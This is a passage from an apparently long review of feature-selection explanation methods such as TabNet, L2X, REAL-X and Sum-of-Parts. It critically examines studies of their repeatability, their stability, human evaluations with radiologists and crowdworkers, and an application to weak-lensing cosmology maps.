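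L2X ranked feature 1 first in all ten runs. This made it more repeatable than TabNet, but it never produced the expected order. Averaging, as in XTab, makes rankings more repeatable, but Uçar and Hajiramezanali acknowledge that it biases the masks for individual inputs towards features that matter overall. Averaging may not help with duplicates either. In the troponin example, the average of the masks from runs 1 and 2 is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which puts age first.

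Wa, Lu and Wang (2023) proposed a score for this kind of repeatability, called InterpreStability, in *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*. They train several models, sum each model's masks over all steps and rows to get feature importances, and compute the correlation between the importances for every pair of models. A pair gets 1 point for a correlation of at least 0.9, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 points for lower bands. The published formula also multiplies the points by the correlations, but five of the six scores below match a plain average of the points.

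The study compared TabNet with a modified version on records of credit card customers, using nine models for each sample size. The modified version, called InterpreTabNet, is not the 2024 model of the same name.

| Training rows | TabNet | Modified TabNet | TabNet pairs with a correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,333 | 0.453 | 0.517 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 0.467 | 0.628 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.591 | 0.617 | 24% |

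TabNet's importances became more repeatable with more data. Part of this increase may come from overlap between training samples, because it is unclear whether the models for each size trained on the same rows. If each model had its own random sample of the 21,000 available rows, two samples of 10,000 would share almost half their rows, while two of 2,333 would share about a ninth.

On a breast cancer dataset with 569 rows, the modified model scored only 0.228, close to the 0.2 given to a pair with almost no correlation, yet it classified 94.7% of the test cases correctly. The dataset includes the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, so different models could easily rely on different columns.

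The modified model scored 0.977 on the full credit card data. This is not comparable with the scores above, because Wa and colleagues report the average correlation instead of the points when every correlation exceeds 0.9. A random forest scored 0.993 on the same data.

Both studies compare importances averaged over a whole table. Comparing the masks that two models give the same patient would be more relevant to explanations of individual predictions, because the averages could agree well even if the masks for many patients did not.

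### What disagreement between runs means

Two models with different masks may both have faithful explanations. If run 1 uses the first troponin column and run 2 uses the second, each mask correctly shows which column its model used. Corrupting the first column would change the predictions of run 1 but not those of run 2.

The disagreement between runs limits what one mask can show about the data. A researcher who saw only run 1 might conclude that the second column is useless or that the hospital needs the first. Deleting the first column and retraining would show that the hospital loses nothing without it. For claims about a disease rather than a model, it is therefore better to train several models and report how often they select each feature, grouping overlapping features where possible.

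### Small changes to the input

Slightly changing the input to a single trained model can also change the explanation. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, argue that tests of this effect should count only cases in which the model still predicts the same class. If the prediction changes, a good explanation should usually change too.

They applied this rule to four methods, including LIME, that explain existing image classifiers. They found that Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a network's internal activations, was the most stable. They did not test models with built-in selection.

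Their numbers should be read with caution. Surprisingly, only 0.8% of images on average kept their predicted class after their brightness was increased by 50%. The reported shares of unchanged predictions average about 13% when grouped by type of change but 35% when grouped by dataset, and these averages should be equal. The study also compares heat maps pixel by pixel after moving or rotating the image, so a heat map that correctly highlights a dog in its new position counts as unstable.

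For models with built-in selection, the way they compute the mask suggests how repeatable their selections will be. TabNet uses sparsemax, which never changes the weights by more than the scores changed, measured as straight-line distance, so its masks can change quickly only if the scores do. Sum-of-Parts instead keeps the top 20% of patches in each group, so a tiny change in attention can swap the last patch included with the first one left out.

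A stability test can penalise a perfect selector, because the right selection sometimes has to change even though the prediction doesn't. In the synthetic dataset Syn4, for example, the sign of X11 decides which of two formulas applies. When X1 = 1, X2 = 2, X3 = 2, X4 = 1, X5 = 1 and X6 = 0, both formulas give U = 2, so the probability that Y = 1 is 0.12 either way. But if X11 rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the correct selection changes from X1, X2 and X11 to X3, X4, X5, X6 and X11.

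A stable explanation can still be wrong. A selector that always picked the same irrelevant feature would pass every stability test. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that their score does not measure faithfulness.

### Two radiologists and 50 chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare selections from four methods on 50 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the four selections in random order and ranked them, with ties allowed, by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart.

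The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X (its jointly trained counterpart), 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X, so REAL-X must have come first almost every time. Because the order was random, a preference among the radiologists for one position on the screen is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The study measures how useful the selections looked to radiologists, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The radiologists did not have to make a diagnosis from the selected parts alone, so the study doesn't show whether they could. Also, L2X could select at most ten blocks of the image, while the other three methods had no fixed limit, and a selection that shows more of the heart may look more useful.

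The radiologists' ranking is also the reverse of the one from EVAL-X, the separate model that scores selections. EVAL-X was right for 54.0% of the L2X selections, 52.3% of the INVASE selections and 51.7% of the BASE-X selections. With 300 test images, these differences are too small to mean much. Still, the radiologists saw clear differences between the three methods, while EVAL-X did almost equally poorly with all of them.

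A stronger study would give radiologists only the selected parts and count their correct diagnoses. It could also include cases where the model was wrong, to see whether the explanations help radiologists notice the errors.

### Guessing which class the model chose

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested Sum-of-Parts on people without specialist knowledge. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a photograph and four copies of it. Each copy highlighted the explanation for a different class, and the workers had to pick which of the four classes the model had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The study used 100 images and three workers per image.

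Most explanation methods did about equally well, and the error bars were too large to tell which was best. With 300 answers per method, the margin of error is about six percentage points even if the answers are independent, and answers about the same image probably are not. You et al. conclude that the Sum-of-Parts groups are distinctive enough to be meaningful. The results are compatible with this, but they don't show that the groups help people more than LIME or SHAP explanations do.

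The task was also ambiguous. The instructions asked which class the worker thought was "correct", but the study was meant to measure whether people could guess the model's prediction. Sum-of-Parts is wrong on about a quarter of these images, and for those the two questions have different answers. Workers could have chosen the outline that best fitted the main object without learning anything about the model. The study paid 5 cents per task, or $7.50 an hour, which implies about 24 seconds per image.

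### Whether fewer features help

Weiqiu You and colleagues justify short explanations partly by citing *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. In that paper's controlled experiments, people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw the model's coefficients.

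Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow the model more when its advice was good, and seeing the coefficients made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

The experiments are less direct evidence for short explanations when a model selects features separately for each input. Participants saw the same features and coefficients every time, so they could learn the rule with practice. When the features change from one input to the next, there may be no simple rule to learn. A short selection could also leave out an unusual value that would have made someone doubt the prediction.

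### Voids and clusters in maps of matter

Weiqiu You and colleagues also worked with cosmologists to see whether Sum-of-Parts could help with a scientific question. Matter bends the light of distant galaxies and distorts their apparent shapes, and cosmologists use these distortions to map where matter lies. They train networks on simulated maps to estimate two properties of the universe: its average matter density (Ω_m) and how strongly the density varies from place to place (σ_8). They want to know which structures in the maps these estimates depend on.

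Sum-of-Parts gave these average weights to groups containing voids, which are emptier than average, and to groups containing dense clusters:

| | Matter density | Density variation |
|---|---|---|
| Voids | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Clusters | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Many void groups received all the weight for a prediction, while most cluster groups shared the weight with other groups. The averages seem to cover only the cases where the model used such a group, so they do not show how often the model used one.

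The labels are quite loose. A group counts as a void if more than 60% of its pixels are below the average density and its total is also below average. It counts as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels are at least three standard deviations above average, so more than 98% of the pixels in a "cluster" group can fall below that threshold. A group can meet both definitions.

In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (2020), Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma et al. had already found that networks use voids. When the maps contained no noise, regions below the average density accounted for 83% to 86% of the importance. With realistic noise, their share fell to between 2% and 13%, and the densest regions became much more important. You et al. describe their own results as new findings in one place and as a validation of this earlier work in another.

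The difference between the two properties is a better candidate for a new finding, because Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues had added the importances for both together. Sum-of-Parts gave both voids and clusters more weight for matter density than for density variation. But voids had about 1.5 times the weight of clusters for both properties, so the difference may come from the group selector rather than from the universe. The model may have used fewer groups to predict matter density, which would raise the average weight of every kind of group.

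A discovery would also have to hold up when someone changes the noise, the network or the random seed. You and colleagues name noise as a next step, and ask whether voids do well partly because they cover much more of the sky than clusters. Golshan and Bayer (2024), in *Massive νs through the CNN lens*, trained networks to detect the effect of neutrino mass on similar maps. Their three best models often focused on different regions of the same map, sometimes empty ones and sometimes dense ones.

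The explanation method needs testing as well. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues replaced all their network's learned parameters with random numbers and checked whether the explanations changed. For one method, deep Taylor decomposition, the old and new importance maps still had a correlation of 0.88. That method mostly highlighted bright structures in the input map, whatever the network had learned. Sum-of-Parts could be tested similarly by randomising the backbone, retraining the other parts and checking whether voids still received the most weight.

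The most convincing evidence would come from changing the data. Golshan and Bayer rescaled their maps to remove the average difference in the power spectrum, which measures how strongly the density varies at each scale. Accuracy in telling two neutrino masses apart then fell from nearly 100% in the best case to 50–60%, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the information was therefore in the power spectrum, which a map of important regions could not have shown.

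An equivalent test for voids would remove their information from the maps, retrain the network and measure how much worse it estimates matter density. Blanking out the voids would not remove all of this information, because their outlines would still reveal their positions and sizes.
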